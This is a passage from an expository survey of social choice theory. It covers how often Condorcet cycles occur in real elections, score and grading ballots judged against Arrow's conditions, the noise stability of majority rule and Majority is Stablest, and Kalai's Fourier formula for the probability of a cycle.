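Barbaro and Kurella (2025) point out in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that in a large electorate, almost every possible ranking appears on some ballot. Strict value restriction therefore rarely holds. But a cycle requires the troublesome rankings to be common, not merely present. Random ballots would produce a cycle in about 9% of large elections with three candidates, and most evidence from political elections points to a much lower figure.

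In *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), Gehrlein surveyed the empirical studies and concluded that cycles had clearly occurred in actual elections but did not appear to be widespread. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review covered 265 elections from studies dating from 1955 to 2010. He counted 25 cycles, or about 9%, and considered the practical importance of the paradox unsettled. The share among all elections is probably lower, because researchers have more reason to write about an election that contains a cycle.

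Newer studies analyse whole collections of ballots. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in ranked elections from three countries and in polls from a free online voting service. Barbaro and Kurella used national surveys in which respondents rated parties or presidential candidates from 0 to 10, and converted the ratings into rankings.

| Collection | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
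|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 (polls with a Condorcet winner) | 33 (polls with a Condorcet winner) | about 26% |
| Surveys of national elections in 59 countries | 253 | up to 9 rated | about 1,700 respondents | 1 (0.4%) |

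The online polls differ mainly because they are so small. With few voters, exact ties are common, and a tie can prevent any candidate from beating every rival even if there is no cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the service, showing that 83% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300 votes. Ties also matter in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which treats data such as Formula 1 seasons and city rankings as elections. Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had a candidate who tied with at least one rival but lost to none.

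Both US cycles depended on small margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had ranked Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election with three candidates, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

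The one cycle in the national surveys, for Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappears when Barbaro and Kurella weight the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They also looked for cycles lower down the rankings and found 5 among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates. Song did the same with 1,022 German surveys about politicians, conducted between 1977 and 2019, and found 206 cycles, some involving ties, in 181,579 sets of three. That is only 0.11% of the sets, but each survey covered about 11 politicians and so contained many sets, which means as many as a fifth of the surveys could include a cycle.

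Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to preferences that are roughly single-peaked. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the GreenLeft, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. D66 beat the VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, but only about 5% of respondents held the ranking that would help to reverse both, which puts the GreenLeft first, the VVD second and the centrist D66 last.

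A single left–right dimension is only part of the explanation. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to summarise the ratings in 34% of elections and three in 49%. Preferences that vary along several dimensions can therefore be orderly enough to avoid the cycles that McKelvey's theorem allows.

### Limits of the evidence

Most elections use plurality and record only first choices, so researchers have ranked ballots from only a few places. Many of these ballots are incomplete. A voter who ranks one candidate out of five reveals nothing about how they compare the other four, and researchers must either leave the voter out of those comparisons or assume a tie. Barbaro and Kurella put unrated parties last. To check their result, they gave those parties the median rating instead, and cycles remained just as rare.

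Surveys avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Respondents often give two parties the same rating, and the choice of parties to include affects which cycles can appear. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out several US presidential elections because the surveys covered only two candidates. They also cite earlier studies that found likely cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

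An election with seven names on the ballot may have only two or three serious contenders, because parties usually choose one candidate each and minor candidates lose to all the leading ones. A rule that gave more candidates a realistic chance might attract more of them and make cycles more common. The frequency of cycles in elections is also a poor guide to their frequency in legislatures, where opponents of a bill can design an amendment to split its supporters. The political scientist J. C. Blydenburgh reported in 1971 that votes in the US House of Representatives had contained cycles in 1932 and 1938.

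Even if cycles are rare, an election law must specify who wins when one occurs. Officials in Minneapolis could not have rejected the 2021 ballots for falling outside the permitted domain. A Condorcet method therefore needs a rule for breaking cycles, although that rule would seldom decide the winner in large political elections.

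## Ballots that record strength of preference

Arrow's theorem is about rankings. A voter who thinks A is excellent and B is terrible submits the same ranking as one who thinks A is excellent and B is nearly as good. Some voting methods use a different kind of ballot, and their supporters argue that this avoids the theorem:

- Approval voting lets voters approve as many candidates as they like and elects the one with the most approvals. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn proposed it in 1978.
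- Score voting asks voters to give every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and elects the candidate with the highest total.
- Majority judgment, designed by Balinski and Laraki, asks voters to grade every candidate and elects the one with the highest median grade. The median is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed in order, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even. If two candidates have the same median, one copy of that grade is removed from each and the remaining medians are compared, as often as necessary.

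These methods can disagree. Suppose 100 voters score three candidates as follows:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 550 | 780 | 225 |
| Median | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Score voting elects B, whom everyone likes reasonably well. Majority judgment elects A, because more than half the voters give A the top score. Under approval voting, B wins by 100 approvals to 55 if voters approve every candidate they score at 5 or more, but A wins by 55 to 45 if they approve only their favourite.

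### Arrow's conditions for scores and grades

Arrow's conditions need to be restated for these ballots. IIA becomes the requirement that the group's ranking of x and y depend only on the scores or grades voters give x and y. Score voting meets this condition, because each candidate's total depends only on that candidate's own scores. Totals are numbers, so ranking candidates by them cannot produce a cycle. If every voter scores x above y, x has the higher total, and with three or more voters nobody is a dictator.

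The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking candidates by their median grades also meets the restated conditions when the number of voters is odd. No voter is a dictator under this method. If one voter grades x above y and everyone else gives the same two grades but swaps them, the medians equal everyone else's grades, so y finishes above x.

Approval voting also meets the restated conditions, but its version of Pareto is weak because it applies only if every voter approves x but not y. If every voter prefers x to y but approves both, the two candidates tie. Approval voting has a justification similar to May's theorem for majority rule. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that it is the only rule for approval ballots that meets neutrality, positive responsiveness and a stronger form of anonymity, under which only the number of approvals for each candidate matters.

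### Why Arrow used rankings

Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference because he thought that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins. One reason for it was that economists wanted to rely on observable behaviour. As Maskin explains, offering someone a choice between x and y can test their claim to prefer x, but no similar test shows how much they prefer it. Offering people lotteries gives some information, but it measures their attitude to risk, which is not the same as strength of preference and has doubtful relevance to an election.

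In 1963 Arrow also used observability to defend IIA, arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that this does not justify ignoring opinions about a candidate who is running. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, preferences about Nader were as observable as preferences about Gore and Bush.

In *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), the economist David Pearce argues that this narrow idea of what counts as meaningful led to an unnatural reading of Arrow's theorem. Economists saw the theorem as a disturbing paradox, and many concluded that work on social welfare was a dead end.

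Arrow's restriction also excluded more than he intended. Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" have an order but no fixed distances between them, so they do not measure utility in the sense he rejected. They still convey information that a ranking leaves out, because a voter who ranks A above B may consider both good or both terrible. In a 2012 interview quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover voters who sort candidates into "three or four classes", and that such ballots change "the nature of voting".

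### Comparing one voter with another

In 1970, Sen examined how much utilities would help. In his framework, each voter has a number for each option instead of a ranking, and the group ranking may depend only on the information those numbers contain. He first considered utilities whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. A voter's gap between x and y can be twice the gap between y and z, but utilities can't be compared between voters. Multiplying all of one voter's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, should therefore not affect the group ranking.

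Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds under this assumption. By the restated IIA, the group's ranking of A and B can depend only on each voter's utilities for A and B. Suppose a voter's utilities are 10 for A and 6 for B. Multiplying both by 2.5 and subtracting 15 gives 10 and 0. A similar change can turn any pair of unequal numbers into any other pair in the same order, so only the voter's order of A and B can affect the result, not the size of the gap. Arrow's theorem therefore applies again.

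Avoiding the theorem therefore requires some comparison between voters, but the kind of comparison depends on the rule. Adding up scores requires a one-point gap to mean the same for every voter. A score of 5 can still mean different things to different voters, because a voter who gives every candidate two points less reduces all the totals equally. Taking the median requires each grade to mean the same for every voter, but the steps between grades need not be equal.

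An example with three voters shows the difference:

| Voter | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |

If voter 2 has the same opinions but grades more strictly, giving both candidates two points less, B still leads on totals, by 12 to 11. But A's median falls to 3 while B's stays at 4, so majority judgment elects B instead of A. If instead all three voters use a scale on which the original 5, 7 and 8 become 7, 8 and 9, the order of the grades is the same, so A still has the higher median. But the totals change to 16 for A and 15 for B, so score voting elects A instead of B.

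Approval voting requires only that voters share a dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable. *Social Choice Theory* gives a similar example from welfare economics, a rule that ranks policies by how many people they leave below a fixed level of welfare. If a chosen person's preference breaks ties, this rule meets all of Arrow's restated conditions.

Whether such comparisons are reasonable depends on the setting. Sen thought they could be justified for a planner who is judging policies and has evidence about people's lives, but an election official has only the ballots. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) reply that a grade need not measure utility. A wine judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. Grading depends instead on judges sharing a language of grades, as they do in diving, gymnastics and piano competitions.

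Balinski and Laraki accept that their method depends on voters sharing a common language of grades. They prove that if each judge's scale can be stretched separately, no method in their framework gives consistent comparisons between final grades, and they call this result Arrow's impossibility. In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau (2016) likewise uses Arrow's theorem to show that, under certain conditions, combined grades do not reliably track any collective sense of better and worse when the graders have different thresholds. Printing the same words on every ballot does not ensure that voters apply them in the same way, and Balinski and Laraki rightly say that it is an open question how to establish a common language for political elections.

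### When voters adjust their scores

Whether score voting satisfies IIA also depends on how voters choose their scores. If each score expresses a fixed judgment of one candidate, score voting satisfies IIA, and a losing candidate can withdraw without changing the winner. In the example with 100 voters, removing C leaves B ahead of A by 780 to 550.

But many voters may give their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0, and score everyone else in between. If C withdraws, B becomes the first group's least favourite, so those 55 voters lower B's score from 6 to 0 and still give A 10. The other 45 already give B 10 and A 0. A now wins by 550 to 450, although C was in last place and no voter has changed their mind about A or B.

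The same habit violates Arrow's original independence condition, which keeps the list of candidates fixed. Suppose C stays in the race, but the first group comes to like C better than B and scores A 10, C 5 and B 0. A then has 550 points, C 500 and B 450. The order of A and B has reversed because the first group changed its opinion of C. The restated IIA still holds, because the scores for B have changed, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted the order of A and B to depend only on what voters think of those two.

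Stretching every voter's scores to run from 0 to 10 removes any information about whose preferences are stronger overall. The resulting rule still gives a consistent ranking, satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, so by Sen's theorem it must violate IIA.

Stretching also assumes a debatable idea of fairness, since it gives a nearly indifferent voter the same range as one whose livelihood is at stake. *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar objection to measuring welfare by how fully people get what they want: it may be unfair to treat a modest person with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

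Approval voting has the same difficulty. While C is running, the first group has a reason to approve both A and B. With only A and B left, approving both has the same effect as abstaining, so a voter who wants to influence the result must approve only one. B, who led A by 100 to 55 when C was running, then loses to A by 55 to 45.

Balinski and Laraki hope that verbal grades will discourage such adjustments, because the meaning of a word like "good" does not depend on who else is competing. They tested their method at a wine competition in the Bordeaux region in 2006, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, assessed 1,247 wines. The judges could choose among five grades, from "Excellent" to "Mediocre", but three of these made up 97% of the grades they gave. This suggests that they did not automatically use the whole scale. But voters who want a particular candidate to win, unlike impartial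 wine judges, have a reason to use the ends of the scale.

### Exaggeration with two candidates

Maskin doubts that utilities can be measured, and he also objects that these ballots reward exaggeration even when there are only two candidates. Under majority rule, a voter who prefers A to B can do no better than vote for A, but under score voting the same voter does best to give A 10 and B 0, however slight the preference. Suppose the 55 voters above honestly score A 10 and B 6 in a two-candidate race, and the other 45 score B 10 and A 0. B wins, but if at least 39 of the 55 lower B's score to 0, A wins.

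A defender of score voting can answer that if everyone exaggerates in a two-candidate election, the result is majority rule, which the usual ranked methods also give. Exaggeration then does no harm compared with those methods, and any honest information about intensity is a gain. But some voters may exaggerate while others do not. A minority with mild preferences can then defeat an honest majority by pretending to care more, and nobody can tell this from the ballots.

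The median offers a better defence against strategic scoring, because extreme scores affect it less. Balinski and Laraki measure the risk for a single candidate by taking the worst case and adding the number of voters who could raise the final grade to the number who could lower it. With 100 voters, the sum is 200 for an average and 101 for a median, and 101 is the lowest possible for any method that meets their basic conditions. Under the median, a voter who wants a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think is right never gains by giving a different one.

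Most voters care more about who wins than about the exact grades. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method in their framework removes the incentive for such voters to exaggerate, but using the median limits it. Suppose A's median is higher than B's, but a voter grades B above A. That voter may be able to lower A's median or raise B's, but not both. To lower A's median, the voter must have graded A at or above it, and to raise B's, the voter must have graded B at or below it. A voter who met both conditions would have graded A above B. Under score voting, a voter can both lower A's average and raise B's unless their scores are already at the ends of the scale.

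One of these changes can still be enough to alter the result. In the example with three voters, A wins with a median grade of 5 to B's 4, although voters 2 and 3 prefer B. Voter 2 can elect B by lowering A's grade from 5 to 0, which reduces A's median to 1. Voter 3 can elect B by raising B's grade from 2 to 10, which increases B's median to 8.

Approval voting avoids the problem if every voter divides the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each. Honest voters then approve exactly the group they prefer, and no other ballot can serve them better. Voters with finer preferences must decide how far down their ranking to approve, and the best choice depends on which candidates have a chance of winning. Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to any kind of ballot. It shows that with three or more possible winners, no method without a dictator can guarantee every voter a ballot that is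 best however the others vote.

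## Noise stability in elections with two candidates

Arrow's theorem and its successors concern whether a rule ever breaks a condition. Another approach is to draw ballots at random and measure how well a rule performs on average. The most detailed work of this kind studies errors in the ballots, measuring how likely the winner is to change if, for example, machines misread a few votes. With two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions, but many real systems, such as elections by district, do not treat all voters alike. Researchers can compare these systems by how likely errors are to change the winner.

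### Corruption, stability and influence

Suppose that each of n voters chooses between candidates +1 and −1 by a fair coin toss. Each vote is then corrupted, meaning replaced by a random vote, with probability ε, independently of the others. On average, half of the replacements match the original, so corrupting 1% of the votes changes only about 0.5% of them. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives the example of a machine that records the opposite vote 1% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 2%.

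The correlation between a vote before and after corruption, meaning the average product of the two, is ρ = 1 − ε. Noise stability applies the same idea to the winner. If f(x) is the winner under the original votes x, and f(y) the winner under the corrupted votes y, then

S(ρ) = E[f(x) f(y)].

The product is +1 if the winner stays the same and −1 if it changes, so the chance of the same winner is (1 + S(ρ))/2.

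A voter's influence is the chance that changing that voter's ballot changes the winner. A dictator has influence 1, and everyone else has influence 0. Heilman derives that under majority rule with n voters, each voter's influence is about √(2/(πn)), which is roughly 1 in 12,500 for 100 million voters.

### The arcsine formula for majority rule

Let X be the sum of the original votes divided by √n, and Y the same for the corrupted votes. Majority rule elects the candidate whose sign matches the sum, so the winner changes when X and Y have opposite signs. By the central limit theorem, for large n the pair behaves like two normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. We can therefore write

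Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of X.

If we plot X and Z as a point in the plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The signs of X and Y differ when the point falls between the lines X = 0 and Y = 0, in one of two opposite wedges. Each wedge has angle arccos ρ, so together they cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. The chance that the winner changes is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, which gives

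S(ρ) = 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

Statisticians know this as Sheppard's formula. At ρ = 0.99, the winner changes about 4.5% of the time, which is nine times the share of votes that change. For small ε, the chance that the winner changes is close to √(2ε)/π, so cutting the error rate to a quarter only halves that chance.

In an electorate of a million voting at random, the typical margin is about 1,000 votes. Corrupting 1% of the votes changes about 5,000 of them, but most of the changes cancel. The margin typically shifts by about 140, so the corruption can change the winner only if the election was already very close.

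Real elections are seldom so close. If a million voters split 51% to 49%, the margin is 20,000, and corrupting 1% of the votes has practically no chance of changing the winner. Even if machines reversed 40% of the votes at random, the expected margin would still be 4,000, and the chance of a different winner would be only about 1 in 45,000. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* makes the same point about electorates in which votes are positively correlated. The arcsine formula describes majority rule when the voters are almost evenly divided, so it does not measure how often errors decide elections.

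### Majorities of majorities

Suppose a country has many large districts of equal size. Each elects a delegate by majority, and a majority of the delegates chooses the winner. At ρ = 0.99, the correlation between a district's result before and after corruption is (2/π) arcsin 0.99, or about 0.910. The delegates' votes are thus themselves random votes with correlation 0.910, and we can apply the formula again:

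S = (2/π) arcsin 0.910 ≈ 0.728.

With two tiers, the winner changes about 13.6% of the time, three times as often as under a single national majority. A few errors can tip a close district, which then counts as much as a district won by a landslide. A third tier would raise the figure to about 24%, and as the number of tiers grows it approaches 50%, the same as choosing a new winner by coin toss. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) calls such a family of rules noise sensitive.

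The ratio of three depends on the number of districts and the amount of corruption. With 51 equal districts and very rare errors, Heilman finds that the two-tier system is 5.7 times as likely as a national majority to change its winner. When errors are this rare, at most one district is likely to change. Any of the 51 districts could change, and the chance that the changed district is decisive is about √(2/(51π)), so the ratio is about 51 × √(2/(51π)), or 5.7. At 1% corruption, more than two districts change on average, so their effects can cancel and the ratio is lower.

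The US electoral college has districts of unequal size, but when Heilman simulated it with state sizes from the 2010 census, the winner was still more than four times as likely to change. In 1976, changing 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have changed the electoral college result, although the national margin was about 1.7 million. But those are the votes an adversary would choose with hindsight, and random errors would be unlikely to fall in the same places.

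### Majority is Stablest

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell conjectured that no other system is more stable under noise than majority rule if both candidates have an equal chance and no voter has much influence. They needed this for Max-Cut, the computer science problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Kalai had earlier conjectured a special case while studying how often pairwise voting produces cycles.

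Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the conjecture. Their Majority is Stablest theorem is that for every ρ from 0 up to 1 and every δ > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that any balanced rule in which every voter's influence is at most τ satisfies

S(ρ) ≤ (2/π) arcsin ρ + δ.

The threshold does not depend on the number of voters. The theorem also covers rules that sometimes choose the winner by lottery.

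The following table compares several rules. The majority and two-tier figures are limits for large electorates.

| Rule | Winner changes, ε = 1% | Winner changes, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always elect +1 | 0% | 0% |
| Dictator | 0.5% | 5% |
| Majority of three chosen voters | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Majority of all voters | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Elect the majority's loser | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Two-tier majority | 13.6% | 24.7% |

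A rule that ignores the ballots is perfectly stable, and only the assumption of balance excludes it. If the candidates do not have equal chances, a more general version of the theorem compares the rule with one that elects +1 when the number of votes candidate +1 receives reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that +1 has the same overall chance of winning under both rules.

The limit on influence excludes dictators, who are the most stable of all balanced rules. To prove this, one writes a rule as a sum of products of votes. The majority of three voters, for example, is

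f = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, and here each of the four squares is 1/4. A product of k votes has correlation ρᵏ with its corrupted version, because each vote contributes a factor of ρ. Different products are uncorrelated, so S(ρ) is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the ρᵏ for its product. For the majority of three, S(ρ) is (3ρ + ρ³)/4.

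A balanced rule has no constant term, so every k is at least 1 and S(ρ) is at most ρ. The two are equal only if every term contains a single vote. Because the rule's output is always +1 or −1, there can then be only one term, so the rule must copy one voter or reverse that voter's choice.

A dictatorship is stable under random errors because they rarely hit the dictator's ballot, but an adversary would target that ballot. Heilman gives an argument by Daniel Kane about an adversary who can change any k votes. If the number of voters is odd, then among all balanced rules, majority rule has the fewest profiles in which the adversary can change the winner. This result holds without a limit on each voter's influence. It follows from Harper's inequality, a theorem about which sets of profiles have the fewest neighbours just outside them.

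The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than low influence. Mossel calls a rule resilient if knowing the votes of any small group barely changes each candidate's chances. Suppose one voter decides whether the winner is the candidate most other voters chose or the opponent. That voter's influence is 1, but knowing their vote without knowing the others doesn't help predict the winner. The rule is therefore resilient, and the theorem applies to it.

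### What the theorem leaves open

Electing the candidate with fewer votes is exactly as stable as majority rule, because reversing both results leaves their product unchanged. Heilman (2022) therefore calls the theorem's name "a bit deceiving" in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*. Requiring that extra support never hurt a candidate excludes this reversed rule.

S(ρ) also has the same limit if half the voters have two votes each and the rest have one, because the central limit theorem still applies. Mossel and Neeman (2012), in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, proved that any balanced, low-influence rule that comes close to the bound is close to a weighted majority of this kind, perhaps with some voters' ballots reversed. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) contains a sharper version of their result.

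Stability therefore gives no reason to prefer equal votes to mildly unequal ones. That reason has to come from anonymity, one of the conditions in May's theorem. Majority is Stablest adds a comparison with systems that violate anonymity, such as two-tier elections, and a measure of how much stability they lose.

The published error bound is also far too weak to guarantee much about a particular electorate. It is proportional to

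(1/(1 − ρ)) × log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ).

With 100 million voters, ρ = 0.99 and the influences voters have under majority rule, the theorem's error term is about 24 times an unspecified constant, while S(ρ) is at most 1. So the theorem is informative mainly about the limit in which influences go to zero.

### How the proof works

The proof replaces the votes with normal variables, for which the Swedish mathematician Christer Borell had already solved the problem. The invariance principle, which Mossel and colleagues proved for this purpose, makes the replacement possible. Once a rule is written as a sum of products, one can substitute any numbers for the votes. The principle is that if all influences are small and no product contains too many votes, substituting independent standard normal variables barely changes the distribution of the sum. For a sum of single votes, this is the central limit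 theorem.

Mossel and colleagues replace the votes with standard normal variables, one at a time. A random vote and a standard normal variable both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0. If we measure the distribution with a smooth function and expand it in powers of the replaced variable, the terms up to the third power agree on average. The remaining error is at most proportional to the square of that voter's influence. If no influence exceeds τ and no product has more than d votes, the influences add up to at most d, so their squares add up to at most τd. The total error is then at most a constant times 10ᵈτ, which goes to zero as τ does.

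The low-influence condition is necessary because a dictator's rule is the single term x₁, and replacing that coin toss with a normal variable changes the rule's distribution completely.

Two difficulties remain. A voting rule can contain products of very many votes, which would make 10ᵈ enormous. Mossel and colleagues first add a little extra corruption, which multiplies each product of k votes by (1 − γ)ᵏ for some small γ and so makes the long products negligible. This hardly affects the answer, because S(ρ) already involves corruption. The other difficulty is that the new sum can fall outside the range from −1 to +1. The invariance principle implies that it rarely falls far outside, so cutting it off at −1 and +1 changes little.

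The remaining problem is geometric. Take two normal random points whose matching coordinates have correlation ρ. Borell's inequality, from 1985, shows that among all regions with a given probability, a half-space is the most likely to contain both points. A half-space is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. Heilman compares this to a soap bubble, which takes the shape with the least surface for its volume. Noise changes the result only by carrying a point across the boundary, and a flat boundary is the smallest possible for a given probability. For a balanced rule, the boundary passes through the origin, so the result depends on the sign of one normal variable. The rule's stability is then (2/π) arcsin ρ, the same as the limit for majority rule.

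Mossel also presents a later proof by induction on the number of voters, which does not use the invariance principle and yields Borell's inequality as well.

### Where majority stops being optimal

Majority rule can be optimal as the number of voters goes to infinity without being exactly optimal for a fixed number of voters. *When Majority Fails* (Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2026) mostly settles two questions of this kind. Both concern correlation distillation, in which two people see related copies of the same random data and try to produce the same random bit without communicating.

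In 1999 Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that, with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the *least* stable of all balanced weighted majorities. This is compatible with Majority is Stablest, because weighted majorities include dictatorships and other rules that give a few voters large influence. The conjecture is false for every odd number of voters from 5 upwards. With five voters, one counterexample gives two of them two votes each and the other three one vote each. This rule differs from majority rule only when the two heavier voters outvote the other three by 4 to 3, and it is slightly less stable when ρ is below about 0.45.

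Kamath and colleagues show that a similar rule is less stable than majority whenever ρ is below about 1 − 8/n², and that the conjecture is true above about that value. With 101 voters, the conjecture is therefore true only when corruption is below about 0.08%, a level at which usually no vote changes.

The other question is which balanced rule lets an observer guess the winner most reliably when some votes are lost instead of changed. Each vote survives with probability p, and the observer sees only the surviving votes. A dictatorship is best when p is above 1/2. O'Donnell and Wright conjectured in 2012 that majority rule is best when p is below 1/2 and the number of voters is odd. *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures* (Ivanisvili and Xie, 2025) gives a rule for five voters that does better than majority rule at p = 0.4. According to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level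 Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the rule came from the language model GPT-5 Pro.

Kamath and colleagues noticed that it is the same five-voter rule as before, with the voters relabelled and some ballots reversed. They prove that for every odd n ≥ 5, majority rule is optimal when p is below about 2/n², but not when p is between about 4/n² and 1/2. With 101 voters, it is therefore certain to be the best rule only if p is below about 0.0002, and at that level there are usually no ballots left to count. With three voters, both conjectures hold throughout.

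These failures are very small. At p = 0.4, the observer guesses correctly 71.51% of the time under the five-voter rule and 71.45% under majority rule. Kamath and colleagues' exact formula puts the advantage of their counterexample over majority rule at less than 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is negligible for any sizeable electorate. Mossel proved in 2010 that, among low-influence rules, majority remains optimal for missing votes in the limit. Kamath and colleagues conjecture that no balanced rule with an odd number of voters, whatever its influences, can beat majority's limiting performance when p is below 1/2.

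## How often pairwise voting must produce a cycle

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule fails on at least one profile. With three candidates and 100 voters, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles without tied rankings, so a rule might fail on fewer than one in 10⁷⁷ of them, too rarely for anyone to notice. *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) gives a formula for the chance that pairwise voting on three candidates avoids a cycle when ballots are random. That chance depends only on the noise stability of the rule that decides each pair.

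### Kalai's formula

Suppose n voters rank A, B and C under impartial culture. Let xᵢ be +1 if voter i prefers A to B and −1 otherwise, and define yᵢ the same way for B against C and zᵢ for C against A. A voter's three numbers can't be all +1 or all −1, because those preferences would form a cycle.

The same two-candidate rule f decides every pair. The result is f(x) for A against B, f(y) for B against C, and f(z) for C against A. This method meets IIA because each result uses only the votes on that pair. We assume that f treats the candidates alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result.

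The group's preferences form a cycle exactly when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are all equal. For any three numbers a, b and c that are each +1 or −1, the expression

3/4 − (ab + bc + ca)/4

is 0 if they are all equal, because the products then add up to 3. Otherwise the products add up to −1 and the expression is 1. Its average over random ballots is therefore the chance of no cycle. By symmetry the three products have the same average, so

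P(no cycle) = 3/4 − (3/4) E[f(x) f(y)].

The votes x and y are correlated. Only the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A give xᵢ and yᵢ the same sign, and the other four give them opposite signs, so the average of xᵢyᵢ is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. A voter who prefers A to B is more likely to have B low on the ballot, and so less likely to prefer B to C. Different voters are independent, so E[f(x) f(y)] is the noise stability of f at a correlation of −1/3:

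P(no cycle) = 3/4 − (3/4) S(−1/3).

Corrupting the votes with ρ = 1/3 and then reversing all of them produces a correlation of −1/3, which random corruption alone cannot do. Reversing every vote also reverses the outcome of f, so S(−1/3) = −S(1/3), and the chance of no cycle equals 3/4 + (3/4) S(1/3). The more often a rule keeps the same winner when two thirds of the votes are replaced at random, the more often it avoids cycles.

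| Rule for each pair | S(1/3) | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority of three voters | 7/27 | 17/18, or 94.4% |
| Majority of five voters | 0.241 | 93.1% |
| Majority, large electorate | 0.216 | 91.2% |
| Two-tier majority, many large districts | 0.139 | 85.4% |
| Majority with more and more tiers | approaches 0 | approaches 75% |

Counting confirms the figure of 1 in 18 for three voters and three candidates. The voters have 216 possible profiles, and a majority cycle occurs only when each voter holds a different one of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or a different one of the three opposite rankings. Three voters can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so 12 profiles produce a cycle.

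For a large electorate, the arcsine formula gives S(1/3) = (2/π) arcsin(1/3), and the chance of no cycle is about 0.912. Mossel traces this figure to a 1952 calculation by Guilbaud. Kalai's formula also applies to any other two-candidate rule, including the two-tier system, which produces cycles about 15% of the time instead of 9%.

### Arrow's theorem from the formula

If f never produces a cycle, then by the formula, S(1/3) must equal 1/3. S(1/3) is the sum of f's squared coefficients, each multiplied by (1/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of votes in that coefficient's product. The squared coefficients total 1. As with the stability of dictators, the sum can reach 1/3 only if f always matches one voter's choice or always reverses it. The Pareto condition rules out the reversal, so f is a dictatorship. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis* is a computer-checked version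 of this proof.

The argument assumes the same rule for every pair, which Arrow did not. Mossel gives a short proof that allows a different rule for each of the three pairs. Suppose voter 1 can sometimes change the result for A against B, and voter 2 can sometimes change the result for B against C. Then we can choose everyone else's votes on A against B so that voter 1 decides the first pair, and everyone else's votes on B against C so that voter 2 decides the second. For the votes on C against A, we set z₁ to the opposite of y₁ and every other voter's zᵢ to the opposite of xᵢ.

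Each ballot now contains two opposite numbers, so it is a valid ranking whatever the values of x₁ and y₂. The result for C against A is already fixed. Voters 1 and 2 can make the other two results match it, which completes a cycle.

A rule without cycles therefore cannot let two different voters affect two different pairs. Either one voter decides everything, or the rule fixes two of the three results in advance so that one candidate always comes first or always comes last. The Pareto condition rules out fixed results, so one voter must decide everything.

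### The best and worst rules

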